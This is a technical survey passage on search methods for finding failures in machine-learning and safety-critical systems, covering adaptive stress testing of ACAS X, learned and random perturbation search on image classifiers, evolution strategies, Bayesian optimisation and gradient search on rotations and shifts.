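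*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) is a testing tool based on this kind of prediction. It applies several changes to the same input, such as blur, brightness and zoom, each at a whole-number strength from 0 (no change) to 5. The robustness score of a combination is the share of a data set that the model still gets right when every input has those changes. With three changes there are 6³ = 216 combinations. TestifAI measures the scores of the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the other 125 with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

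If the changes acted independently, the tool could estimate the share of pictures that survive a combination by multiplying the shares that survive each change. For example, if 90% of the pictures survive one change, 80% survive another and 70% survive a third, then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, should survive all three. Arif and colleagues propose checking this rule on the pairs and, where it holds, using it for larger combinations.

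That step is reasonable but not certain. Suppose a data set has four equally common kinds of picture. One kind fails under every change, and each of the others survives a different pair of the three changes but fails under the remaining one. Half the pictures survive any single change and a quarter survive any two, as multiplying the rates predicts. Multiplying also predicts that an eighth will survive all three, but none do. The four-test array above has the same pattern, and 111 can't be identified as missing from any pair of its columns. The random forest doesn't assume independence, but it can't detect such a case either if its data cover only single changes and pairs.

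To test the predictions, Arif and colleagues ran all 216 combinations on five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in street scenes and traffic signs, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. More than 90% of the predicted scores were within 0.1 of the true ones, but that figure includes the 91 combinations used for training, on which the forest should do well. A harder test is the 27 combinations in which all three changes have a strength of 3 or more, none of which were used for training. The forest's estimate of their average score was off by up to 0.109. The paper's summary figure, an aggregate error below 7%, is therefore too optimistic for the harshest conditions.

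A full run on the question pairs took 47.3 hours because the model had to judge 1,000 pairs under each of the 216 combinations. Skipping the combinations of three changes removes 58% of the work. TestifAI can also stop testing a combination once its score settles, which raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on four of the tasks. With four changes to combine, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations have two changes or fewer. Running the small combinations first gave better predictions than running the same number of combinations chosen at random.

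In these models, the effects of paired changes predict much of the effect of three or four changes. This finding is weaker than the interaction rule because it concerns average accuracy. If the tool correctly predicts a score of 0.9 for some combination, one input in ten still fails, and the tester doesn't know which. The predictions were also less accurate for digits and traffic signs, and the five models are small by current standards. If a tester suspects that three changes interact in a way that pairs don't show, Arif and colleagues suggest also running a modest number of three-change tests, which improved the predictions in their experiments.

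Stacking changes can also make a picture unrecognisable, in which case a wrong answer is not a fault. TestifAI can predict a standard measure of picture quality the same way it predicts robustness. But Arif and colleagues show two altered photographs with the same quality score, only one of which people can identify, so a person still has to check the pictures.

### Searching sequences of events

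A covering array treats a test as a set of choices made all at once. Many failures develop over time, and for these the order of events also matters. If a simulated pedestrian can do one of five things each second, a 50-second test has 5^50 possible sequences, or about 10^35.

Adaptive stress testing builds the sequence one step at a time, using the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for ways that two aircraft carrying ACAS X could still nearly collide, which they defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

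They treat the search as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the simulator is in some state s, which includes the positions and speeds of the aircraft. The search picks a disturbance x, for example a turn by one of the pilots. The simulator then moves to the next state and the search receives a reward, which depends on how far the run has got:

- At each step before the end, the reward is log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is how likely the disturbance is in that state.
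- If the run ends in a failure, the reward is a constant R that is zero or more.
- If the run ends without a failure, the reward is −d, where d is how close the aircraft came to each other.

The search tries to maximise the total. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the failing run with the highest total is also the most likely one. Suppose R is 0 and two runs end in failure. The first has three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, so its probability is 0.025 and its total is about −3.7. The second has three steps with probability 0.2 each, so its probability is 0.008 and its total is about −4.8. The search therefore ranks the first run higher.

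The penalty for a miss must be large enough, or the search will favor ordinary flights that pass safely over unusual ones that fail. Two aircraft that avoid a near collision are at least 100 feet apart, so if d is in feet, a safe run loses at least 100 points. One of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found had a likelihood of 5.3 × 10^−18, so it loses only about 40 points. If d were in miles, a safe run would lose a small fraction of a point, and the penalty would do little to steer the search toward failures.

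Once a run fails, the reward depends only on how likely the run is, as in any search for the most likely failure. This suits a system like ACAS X, because no collision-avoidance system can prevent every collision if the other pilot behaves strangely enough.

### Using random seeds as the choices

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program that keeps track of the encounter internally. They could not read or set its state, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers instead. A random number generator starts from a whole number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. At each step the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the pilots' next commands. Turn rates, climb rates and accelerations are continuous, but the search chooses only from a list of seeds.

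A sequence of seeds also identifies a state. To return to the situation after ten steps, the search restarts the simulator and replays the same ten seeds. It can then try a new seed for the eleventh step. The tester can reproduce a failure in the same way, by replaying all the seeds that led to it.

One drawback of using seeds is that nearby numbers don't necessarily produce similar disturbances. Seed 41 may produce a gentle left turn and seed 42 a steep climb. If seed 41 almost causes a collision, the search can keep it and vary what happens afterwards, but it cannot directly make the same turn slightly tighter. It can only draw more seeds, one of which might produce that turn. The simulator also has to report how likely each disturbance was, so the method requires some access to the simulator even though it treats ACAS X as a black box.

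### Tree search and progressive widening

The search stores its results in a tree. The starting situation is the root, each seed tried from there is a branch, and each branch leads to a new situation with branches of its own. *Monte Carlo tree search* grows the tree by repeating four steps. It follows promising branches from the root until it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, adds that situation, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the run's total reward to update the average reward of every branch it took.

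To choose between existing branches, it computes this value for each seed x in situation s and takes the highest:

Q(s, x) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q is the average reward after choosing x, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, N(s, x) is the number of times the search chose x there, and c sets how much the search explores. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. Suppose the search has visited a situation 100 times. One seed has an average reward of −200 from 50 tries, and another has −230 from 5 tries. The formula adds 30 to the first and 96 to the second, giving −170 and −134. The search therefore tries the second seed again despite its lower average, because five tries are too few to judge it reliably.

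This works only if the search returns to the same branches. There are so many seeds that it could pick a new one on every visit, and then every branch would have a single try and the averages would mean nothing. *Progressive widening* prevents this by limiting the number of branches. The search adds a new seed in a situation only while the number already there is below

k · N(s)^α

Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85. The search adds a seed on the first visit, reuses it on the second, and adds another on the third. The limit is about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000, by which point each seed at the root has been tried about six times on average. Raising α broadens the search but leaves less information about each branch, while a search with a smaller α is narrower and may never try the seed that matters.

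### What the search found in collision-avoidance software

Lee and colleagues used tree search to look for near collisions in 100 encounters between two aircraft, drawn from a model of US air traffic based on radar data. With 2,000 simulations per encounter, the search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per encounter, it found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. They also ran plain random simulation on two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time as the tree search, and it found no near collisions.

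The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search produced a near collision, and has little to do with how often one would happen. When researchers simulated almost six million encounters from the same kind of traffic model without steering them towards failure, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about one in 5,700 encounters, compared with about one in 4,600 for TCAS, the older system it replaces. For the other 82 encounters in the search, nobody knows whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it.

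Several of the failures came from bad timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to react, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. This can happen because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

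The estimated likelihood of a failure depends on how the pilots are modelled. Some simulated near collisions happened because a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive a traffic alert beforehand, which the simulation left out.

They also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. They ran two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the search when only the chosen system failed. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 encounters, or 27,000 runs in all. ACAS X alone had a near collision in 28 runs, and TCAS alone in 39. The 28 runs came from only 10 encounters, and the 39 from 22. Runs from the same encounter can be very similar, so the number of encounters is the better comparison, and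 it favours ACAS X more strongly.

Repeats can inflate a count of failures. In *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss (2021) used tree search to test software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. A test fails if the length of a turn is wrong by more than 10 feet. In 5,000 runs, tree search found 4,394 failures and random sampling found 5. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the worst results so far, found 24. But many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from one another. The methods differed less in the number of runs they needed to find a first failure: 61 for tree search, 128 for random sampling and 249 for the cross-entropy method.

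Moss also changed the reward to give severe failures more weight, but as a side effect the search will avoid mild ones. The reward is log p − d, multiplied by 100 if the run fails, and d is negative for a failure. If log p is −300, a mild failure with d = −100 scores −20,000, while a run that passes with d = 100 scores −400. A tester who wants to find both kinds of failure can add a bonus for failing instead of multiplying.

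Sometimes the search chooses from a list at each step. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a self-driving policy on a simulated motorway. The search controls the eight nearest cars, each of which can change lane to the left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on, so there are 5^8 = 390,625 combinations per step. The probability of each combination is hard to estimate because real drivers react to one another, so multiplying eight separate probabilities would be wrong.

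Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore replaced the likelihood in the reward with a measure of danger based on human judgment. They trained a neural network on situations that people had labelled as dangerous or not, and the search received a higher reward for situations that the network classified as dangerous. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead. In one of two starting situations, the median share of a failing run that broke formal safe-driving rules was 32%, compared with 21% for a search that used only the distance. However, because the reward no longer includes likelihood, the tester doesn't know which failures are likely.

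### Learning which change to apply

A learned search can also choose from a list of changes to an input. Sagar and colleagues tested image classifiers with the 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation described earlier, using a *deep Q-network*. This is a neural network that takes a picture and estimates, for each combination, the total reward that will follow if the search applies it. The search then applies either the combination with the highest estimate or one picked at random. The share of random picks falls from 100% at the start of training to 60% at the end.

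The reward is −1 if the classifier still labels the picture correctly. If it labels the picture incorrectly, the reward is K · ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is its confidence in the wrong answer and K is a constant. A small number in the denominator prevents division by zero. This reward rises with confidence. With K = 1, a mistake at a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of about 2.2, while a mistake at 0.2 gives about −1.4, which is lower than the −1 for a correct answer. The search therefore learns to cause high-confidence mistakes and may avoid low-confidence ones.

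Sagar and colleagues use the network in two ways. Coarse exploration applies a complete combination at once and searches the whole list for regions where the classifier fails. Fine exploration starts from a chosen point and makes one small change after another. Each step carries a 5-point penalty, so the search learns to reach a failure with few changes. When fine exploration starts from the unaltered picture, it measures how little the picture must change before the classifier's answer changes. On ResNet50, it relied mostly on darkening the picture.

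They compared coarse exploration with random search, three versions of a greedy search, and a threshold search. The greedy search returns more often to places where it has found failures. The threshold search stays in one place until it gets five passes in a row.

| Classifier | Failures, random search | Failures, greedy and threshold | Failures, deep Q-network | Entropy, random search | Entropy, deep Q-network |
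|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33 | 37 to 44 | 499 | 6.92 | 5.69 |
| ResNet50 | 22 | 18 to 22 | 153 | 6.79 | 5.88 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 13 | 11 to 22 | 109 | 6.79 | 5.99 |

The search produced 499 failed tests on AlexNet and 153 on ResNet50. There are only 125 combinations, so both totals must include repeats of the same combinations, presumably on different pictures. The totals therefore do not show how many different weaknesses the search found.

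The simple searches also had a different task. They chose which class of picture to test, such as goldfish or vultures, while the deep Q-network chose how to alter the picture. A greedy search over the 125 combinations might have done much better than 40.

The low counts are puzzling. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly, so 1,000 unaltered pictures should produce about 435 failures. The same calculation gives about 190 for ResNet50 and 140 for EfficientNetV2, both more than the deep Q-network found. Sagar and colleagues timed their searches over 1,000 steps. If the counts come from runs of that length, some mistakes cannot have counted as failures. If the runs were shorter, it is unclear how many steps produced each count. Either way, dividing 499 by 33 does not show that the learned search is 15 times as good.

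Entropy measures how evenly a search spreads its choices. If the search makes choice i with probability p_i, the entropy is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. It is highest when all choices are equally common, which for 125 combinations gives log₂ 125 = 6.97. The random searches come close to this maximum. An entropy of 5.69 is equivalent to using about 52 combinations equally often and ignoring the rest.

Entropy directly measures how varied the search's choices are, though Sagar and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as greater certainty about the failures. A search that picked the same combination every time would have an entropy of zero, even if the classifier never failed on it. Low entropy together with many failures is a good sign for someone who wants the worst case, because a search that has found the worst region ought to concentrate there. But it also suggests that the search has hardly looked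 at part of the list, which is a problem for anyone who wants a map of all the weaknesses.

The obvious baseline for a search over 125 combinations is to test them all. Sagar and colleagues' random search took 10.3 seconds for 1,000 tests of AlexNet and 288 seconds for EfficientNetV2. At those speeds, testing every combination on 100 pictures would take about two minutes for AlexNet and an hour for EfficientNetV2. This would give a failure rate for each combination, with no gaps or repeats. Learned search is easier to justify on longer lists. Sagar and colleagues also tried 15,625 combinations, and testing EfficientNetV2 on all of them in the same way would take more than five days.

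The experiments date from 2024 and the newest of the three classifiers from 2021, so the counts are weak evidence about current models, but the method of repair is still of interest. Sagar and colleagues found the change most likely to cause failures, then retrained the model on it. Before retraining, the worst change for BART, a model that summarises text, was deleting a random word; afterwards, it was repeating one. A tester who repairs a model this way has to run the search again, because the next weakness may be elsewhere on the list.

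Sagar and colleagues write that deep Q-networks can handle continuous actions, but the standard algorithm cannot. After each test it updates its estimate with

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the size of the update, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and the maximum runs over every action a′. With 125 actions, the network returns 125 numbers and the computer picks the largest. A rotation that could take any value between 0 and 25 degrees would need infinitely many outputs. All of Sagar and colleagues' own experiments used lists. Even then, a network with a separate output for each combination has no built-in knowledge that 10 degrees lies between 5 and 15, so it has to learn from its tests that neighbouring rotations give similar results. RoboMD, a later method for testing robots, places the choices in a learned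 continuous space instead.

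## Searching continuous ranges

Values in a continuous range have neighbours, unlike items in an unordered list. If the invented vehicle detector barely recognises a car at 120 degrees, it will probably do badly at 122, so the result of one test can help to choose the next. Search methods differ in how much they rely on this.

### Random and evenly spread sampling

Random sampling doesn't use the graded score, so it can't get stuck on a plateau or in a misleading dip. It works with any number of parameters as long as failures fill a reasonable share of the space, but it can take tens of thousands of tests to hit a small failure region in several dimensions.

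Random draws also bunch up by chance. Corso and colleagues describe a measure of this called star discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all regions, between the share of the tests that fall inside a region and the share of the space that the region occupies. If 12 of 33 random angles fall below 45 degrees, a quarter of the range has received 36% of the tests, a difference of 0.11.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads tests more evenly than random draws. It cuts each range into as many slices as there are tests and places one test in each slice of each range. With 40 pictures, the slices of viewing angle are 4.5 degrees wide, so a 9-degree failure window always contains a whole slice and therefore a picture. Forty random angles would miss the window 13% of the time. The guarantee covers only failures that depend on one parameter. If the failures fill a small box in three dimensions,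 Latin hypercube sampling is little better than random draws at finding them.

### Simulated annealing on the viewing angle

Simulated annealing is a random walk that prefers lower scores. From the current setting x, it proposes a nearby setting x′ and runs the test. If the score s(x′) is lower, the walk moves there. If it is higher, the walk still moves there with probability

exp(−β · (s(x′) − s(x)))

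where β controls how reluctant the walk is to go uphill. Corso and colleagues report that a typical choice is to adjust β until the walk accepts about half of its proposals.

Suppose the company fixes brightness at 0.6 and distance at 30 metres and searches only the viewing angle. In this invented example, the detector's score dips to 0.25 at 55 degrees, climbs to 0.38 at 90, falls below zero between 128 and 137 degrees, and climbs to a second peak at 160. The walk starts at 40 degrees with β = 20, and its steps are typically about 20 degrees long.

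| Picture | Angle | Score | Chance of accepting | Random number drawn | Walk is now at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.30 | (start) | | 40 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.25 | 1 | | 52 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 52 |
| 4 | 66 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 66 |
| 5 | 84 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 84 |
| 6 | 107 | 0.26 | 1 | | 107 |
| 7 | 130 | −0.03 | failure found | | |

At pictures 4 and 5, the walk accepted a worse score, which took it out of the dip at 55 degrees and over the hump at 90. The random numbers were lucky, and with others the walk might have fallen back into the dip and stayed there for dozens of pictures. Seven random angles would have had a 30% chance of hitting the window anyway.

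The method doesn't need the score's slope and works even if the score jumps, but nearby settings must usually have similar scores. If β is too high, the walk gets stuck in the first dip it finds. If β is too low, or the score is flat, the walk accepts nearly every step and becomes slow random sampling. The method can handle dozens of parameters, but progress slows as their number grows because fewer random directions lower the score.

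A proposal can also fall outside a parameter's range. The "hit and run" version that Corso and colleagues describe avoids this by picking a random direction, calculating how far it can move before passing a limit, and drawing a point within that distance. A parameter close to its limit shortens the step for all the others, so a later version chooses a separate distance for each parameter.

### Evolution strategies

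An evolution strategy keeps a group of μ settings instead of one, and makes λ new settings by copying and altering members of the group. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard forms. The (μ + λ) form keeps the best μ of the old and new settings together, whereas the (μ, λ) form keeps the best μ of the new settings only. Discarding the old settings lets the search escape a local optimum, but it risks losing the best result found so far.

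They used both forms to design roads on which the camera-based driver in the BeamNG simulator would leave its lane, scoring each road by the car's distance from the centre of the lane. They compared their methods with five tools from a 2021 testing competition. In the runs with less strict driving limits, the (μ + λ) form triggered considerably more failures than any of those tools, and its failures were about as varied as those of the competition's most productive tool.

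CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also learns which parameters to change together. It draws each round of settings from a bell-shaped distribution:

x = m + σ · z, with z drawn from N(0, C)

Here m is the centre, σ is the overall step size and the matrix C sets the distribution's shape. After running the tests, the method moves m towards the settings with the lowest scores and stretches C along the directions that led to them. If the detector does worst on cars that are dark and far away, the distribution tilts so that later settings lower brightness and raise distance together. The step size grows while m keeps moving in the same direction and shrinks when successive moves cancel out.

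CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so a pass can score 0.3 or 300 as long as worse tests score lower. It can handle a rough score, but if all the scores in a round are equal, there is no ranking to guide the search and it drifts. The covariance matrix has 6 distinct entries for three parameters and 1,953 for 62. Learning more entries takes more tests, so the basic method suits problems with up to a hundred or so parameters. The search gets stuck when the distribution shrinks around a dip that contains no failure. The usual remedy is to restart it with more settings per round.

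The company has 33 pictures for each combination of weather, colour and background. CMA-ES usually tries seven settings per round for three parameters, so 33 pictures allow fewer than five rounds, too few to learn much about C. The company would do better to use random draws to find the two or three worst combinations and run CMA-ES on those.

### Bayesian optimisation

When each test takes minutes, it is worth spending more computing time on choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate, usually a *Gaussian process*, to all the tests so far. The surrogate gives a predicted score and an uncertainty at every untested setting. The uncertainty grows with distance from earlier tests.

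One common rule picks the setting with the lowest value of μ − ασ, where μ is the predicted score, σ the uncertainty and α a constant. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.10 ± 0.02 at 120 degrees and 0.20 ± 0.15 at 165 degrees. With α = 2, the values are 0.06 and −0.10, so the search tests 165 degrees, where the uncertainty is larger. With α = 0, it would test 120 degrees. Another rule, expected improvement, picks the setting that should lower the best score so far by the most on average.

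The surrogate includes an assumption about how quickly the score varies. If the real score changes faster than that, the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are too low at untested settings, and the search can miss a narrow failure. The same problem occurs if the score jumps. Corso and colleagues say the method's drawback is that it scales poorly to many dimensions and many tests. About twenty parameters is a common practical limit for the basic version. The same paper describes two workarounds for the poor scaling. One fits a global surrogate and separate local ones, and the other searches a random lower-dimensional slice of the space.

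This method suits a budget like the braking test's 180 runs well. But the vehicle detector processes pictures so quickly that choosing a picture could easily take longer than testing it.

### Following the gradient

Gradient descent moves every parameter at once in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

x ← x − η · ∇s(x)

where ∇s(x) is the list of slopes and η the step size. If a step leaves the permitted range, *projected* gradient descent moves it back to the nearest permitted point. Work on adversarial examples usually raises the model's loss, a number that says how wrong its answer is, and so calls the same procedure gradient ascent.

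The method needs a score whose slopes are informative and lead to a failure. With white-box access, it handles millions of parameters. Starting at 40 degrees on the invented angle curve, it would move to the dip at 55 degrees and stop because the slope there is zero. It would reach the failure only if it started between the peaks at 90 and 160 degrees, which is 39% of the range.

The tester can restart the gradient search from several random angles. Six starts have about a 95% chance that at least one lies between the two peaks. If each start takes ten steps, and each step needs two pictures to estimate the slope, the search uses 120 pictures. Random sampling needs only 59 for the same chance, so gradient search is wasteful on a single range.

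In three dimensions, the comparison reverses and following slopes takes fewer pictures than random draws, provided that the slopes leading to the failure are equally wide in each parameter and the parameters do not interact. The share of good starts is then 0.39³, or about 6%, so 50 starts are enough for a 95% chance of finding the failure. At ten steps per start and four pictures per step, this search uses exactly the company's 2,000 pictures, while random draws would need about 24,000. The calculation depends entirely on wide, smooth slopes, which a real model may not have.

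### Small rotations and shifts of photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how well gradients work on a search with three parameters. They rotated a picture by up to 30 degrees and shifted it horizontally and vertically by up to about 10% of its size, which is 3 pixels for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 24 for those of ImageNet. For each picture, they looked for a setting that the classifier got wrong, using three methods:

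- A grid with 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 settings in all.
- Gradient ascent from a random start, with 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range.
- Ten random settings, of which they kept the worst.

The table shows the share of pictures that the standard models still got right. The column for a single random setting comes from the same experiments.

| Data set | Unaltered | One random setting | Worst of 10 random | 200 gradient steps | 775-point grid |
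|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ten random settings caused about 81% of the drop in accuracy that the grid caused, and 200 gradient steps caused about 33%. The gradient search started from a random setting, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it lowered accuracy by roughly as much as a single random setting would. The gradient steps helped more on digits, but still less than ten random tries.

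Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift for a few pictures to find out why gradient search often misses a classifier's mistakes. The surfaces had many local peaks where the loss was still low, so a search that climbs to the nearest peak usually stops before the classifier makes a mistake. The digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled the ImageNet classifier formed separate bands, with angles it classified correctly in between.

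Rotating or shifting a picture cuts off its corners, which could itself explain the errors, so they repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture. The CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on the grid still fell to 6.6% after it was retrained on pictures with the border. Training on random rotations and shifts helped much more on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on the grid rose to 58.9%, than on ImageNet, where it reached only 32.9%.

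The grid can miss failures too. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, tested nine models on the same 775 settings and on a finer grid of 7,500. The finer grid lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points, so the coarse grid had already found most of the failures. They also found that gradient search was weak, with one CIFAR-10 model getting 88.8% right against it and 64.3% against the grid. However, they had trained that model on settings found by gradient search, which gives it an advantage against that method.

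### Why gradients work on pixels

Gradient search is the standard way to find adversarial pixel changes, and Engstrom and colleagues note that it consistently finds high-loss inputs in pixel space. Much of the difference comes from the number of parameters. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and the score has a slope of 0.002 in each. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, then lowers the score by 150,528 × 0.002 / 255, or about 1.2, which is more than enough to turn the detector's best possible score of 0.5 into a failure.

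A pixel search can therefore succeed before it has moved far enough for the slopes to change much. A rotation may have to turn the picture by 20 degrees to reach a failure, and the slope at the start is a poor guide to the score at that angle. Extra dimensions also make a search less likely to get stuck in a dip, because that happens only where no direction lowers the score. A pixel search has 150,528 dimensions to move in, compared with three for rotation and shifts.

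### Would more restarts have closed the gap?

Engstrom and colleagues ran the gradient search from one starting point per picture. Ten would almost certainly have done far better, because ten starting points are also ten random settings. With ten starts, if the search had counted every failure it found, including those at the starting points, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have fallen to about 20% even if the gradient steps had contributed nothing.

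Restarts would therefore have closed most of the gap on CIFAR-10, but much of the improvement would have come from random sampling. They would also have taken more computation than the grid. Ten starts of 200 steps need 2,000 gradient calculations per picture, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, while the grid needs 775 forward passes. A fair test would give each method the same computing time and compare many short gradient runs with random draws. With only three parameters, there is little reason to expect the gradient runs to do better.

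### Newer vision models and a search that divides the range

The models in these experiments are old, but newer ones still react abruptly to small shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that shifting test images by one pixel significantly changed the representation that OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two large general-purpose vision models, computed for about 40% of them. The representation is the list of numbers that other software uses to classify an image. A changed representation does not always lead to a wrong answer, but if a one-pixel shift can change it this much, a slope is a poor guide to the effect of a ten-pixel shift.

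*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) tests a camera-based system for landing aircraft. A YOLOv8-Pose network finds the four corners of the runway, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. A test fails if the calculated position is wrong by more than 1,000 metres. The tests varied the camera's roll angle by up to 30 degrees either way, and some also varied the contrast. Gradient search often did worse than random sampling, even with only one or two parameters to search.

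The ordinary solver supplies no gradients, so the gradient search used a substitute. On the network's corner predictions, the two solvers had similar median errors (6.8% for the substitute and 5.9% for the original). Theau and Ducoffe take this as evidence that the shape of the score caused the poor result. But the substitute also made some very large errors (mean 58.6%), so it may have contributed.

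Their best results came from GeoRobust, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*. GeoRobust uses no gradients. It tests the centre of the search space, divides the space into thirds along each parameter and tests the centres of the resulting boxes. Then it divides the most promising boxes in the same way.

GeoRobust chooses promising boxes using the Lipschitz argument that can turn a grid search into a proof. If the score changes by at most K per unit of distance, a box with centre c and half-width r cannot contain a score below s(c) − K · r. K is unknown, so the search selects boxes with the lowest such limit for at least one possible K. A small K favours boxes with low scores at the centre, and a large K favours large boxes, which could still contain a failure.

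On the invented angle curve, the search first tests 90 degrees, then 30 and 150. The score at 150 is 0.20, the lowest of the three, so the search divides that third of the range and tests 130 and 170. The fourth picture, of the car at 130 degrees, is a failure. The search finds it this early partly because 130 happens to be the centre of a box.

Because the search always divides one of the largest boxes, it eventually covers the whole space and cannot stay stuck in a dip. It can need as many tests as a full grid, which is 3^(nD) for n parameters with D divisions each. Three parameters with three divisions each can take 19,683 tests, so the method suits a handful of parameters. In Theau and Ducoffe's tests, it narrowed the area still under consideration by more than 80% within ten rounds. This does not prove that the discarded area is safe, because the search may return to it later. The search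 is also guaranteed to find the worst case only if the score is continuous, and a score can jump when the network switches from one candidate runway to another.

Wang and colleagues ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, the design behind many current vision models. Models with more parameters tended to be more robust to rotation, shifting and scaling, and adding layers helped more than widening them. Larger models will therefore probably have fewer failures, so ten random tries are less likely to find one.

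### Searching the settings of a face simulator

In the tests of face-recognition networks described earlier, Ruiz and colleagues searched up to 62 simulator settings. The simulator gave no gradients, so they used a *policy gradient*, which learns a distribution over settings. The distribution is a bell curve in 62 dimensions with a fixed width and a movable centre μ. The search draws some settings x, renders the faces, and gives each a reward R that is higher the closer the network came to failing. It then moves the centre in the direction

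(R − b) · (x − μ) / σ²

averaged over the draws, where b is a typical reward and σ² the variance of the curve. Settings that did better than b pull the centre towards them, and the others push it away.

They compared this search with three simpler ones: uniform random draws, draws from a much wider bell curve, and a random search that takes small steps. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows how many of 100 batches of 200 wide draws should contain at least one failure, given the rate in the third column.

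| Network | Failures in 1,000 uniform draws | Failures in 1,000 wide draws | Small-step search, successful runs of 100 | Policy gradient, successful runs of 100 | Wide draws, expected successful batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 | 75 |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 | 55 |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 99 |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 | 33 |

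Ruiz and colleagues report these results as accuracies, for example 99.9% under uniform draws and 49% under the guided search. These two figures are not comparable because the first is a share of single tests and the second a share of whole runs, each with up to 200 rounds of tests. With equal budgets, the guided search still clearly beats uniform draws and the small-step search, but the wide draws should beat it on three of the four networks. Most of these estimates are based on only a few failures, so the result is clear only for the third network.

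The wide bell curve probably did well because it produces more extreme faces. Its standard deviation is half the width of each parameter's range, so nearly a third of its values fall outside the range unless the simulator cuts them off. The failures Ruiz and colleagues show often have exaggerated features, such as a long nose or a tucked jaw. When failures lie near the edges, drawing more tests there can help as much as a clever search, though a person should check that the faces are still plausible.

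The unsuccessful guided runs usually settled at a point where the network nearly failed. A tester can then restart the search, as with any search that follows a local slope.

Once a search has found a failure, the tester may want to know how large the failure region is. Ruiz and colleagues lay a grid around the failing setting, test its nearest neighbours, then test the neighbours of each one that fails, until passing tests surround the region. This maps the region clearly when there are two parameters and each point has four neighbours, but a full map is infeasible with 62 parameters because each point then has 124.

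### When random search holds up

Results from driving tests are also mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated a study in which a reinforcement learning search, which learns from rewards, had beaten random testing. The replication did not confirm that advantage, but a redesigned version did outperform random testing, using a deep network better suited to the states and actions of the driving problem. Whether reinforcement learning beat random testing therefore depended on the details of the search. Results on the falsification benchmarks in the ARCH-COMP report depended on the problem as well, since random draws beat two guided tools on an easy requirement but never found a violation of a harder one.

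Random search does well when failures are common, because it finds one before a guided search has learned anything. It also does well when the score is rough or flat, because earlier results then help little in choosing the next point, and when there are only a few parameters, because a few dozen draws cover the space reasonably well. Guided search is most useful when failures are rare, the score falls gradually towards them, and there are too many parameters for random draws to cover the space.

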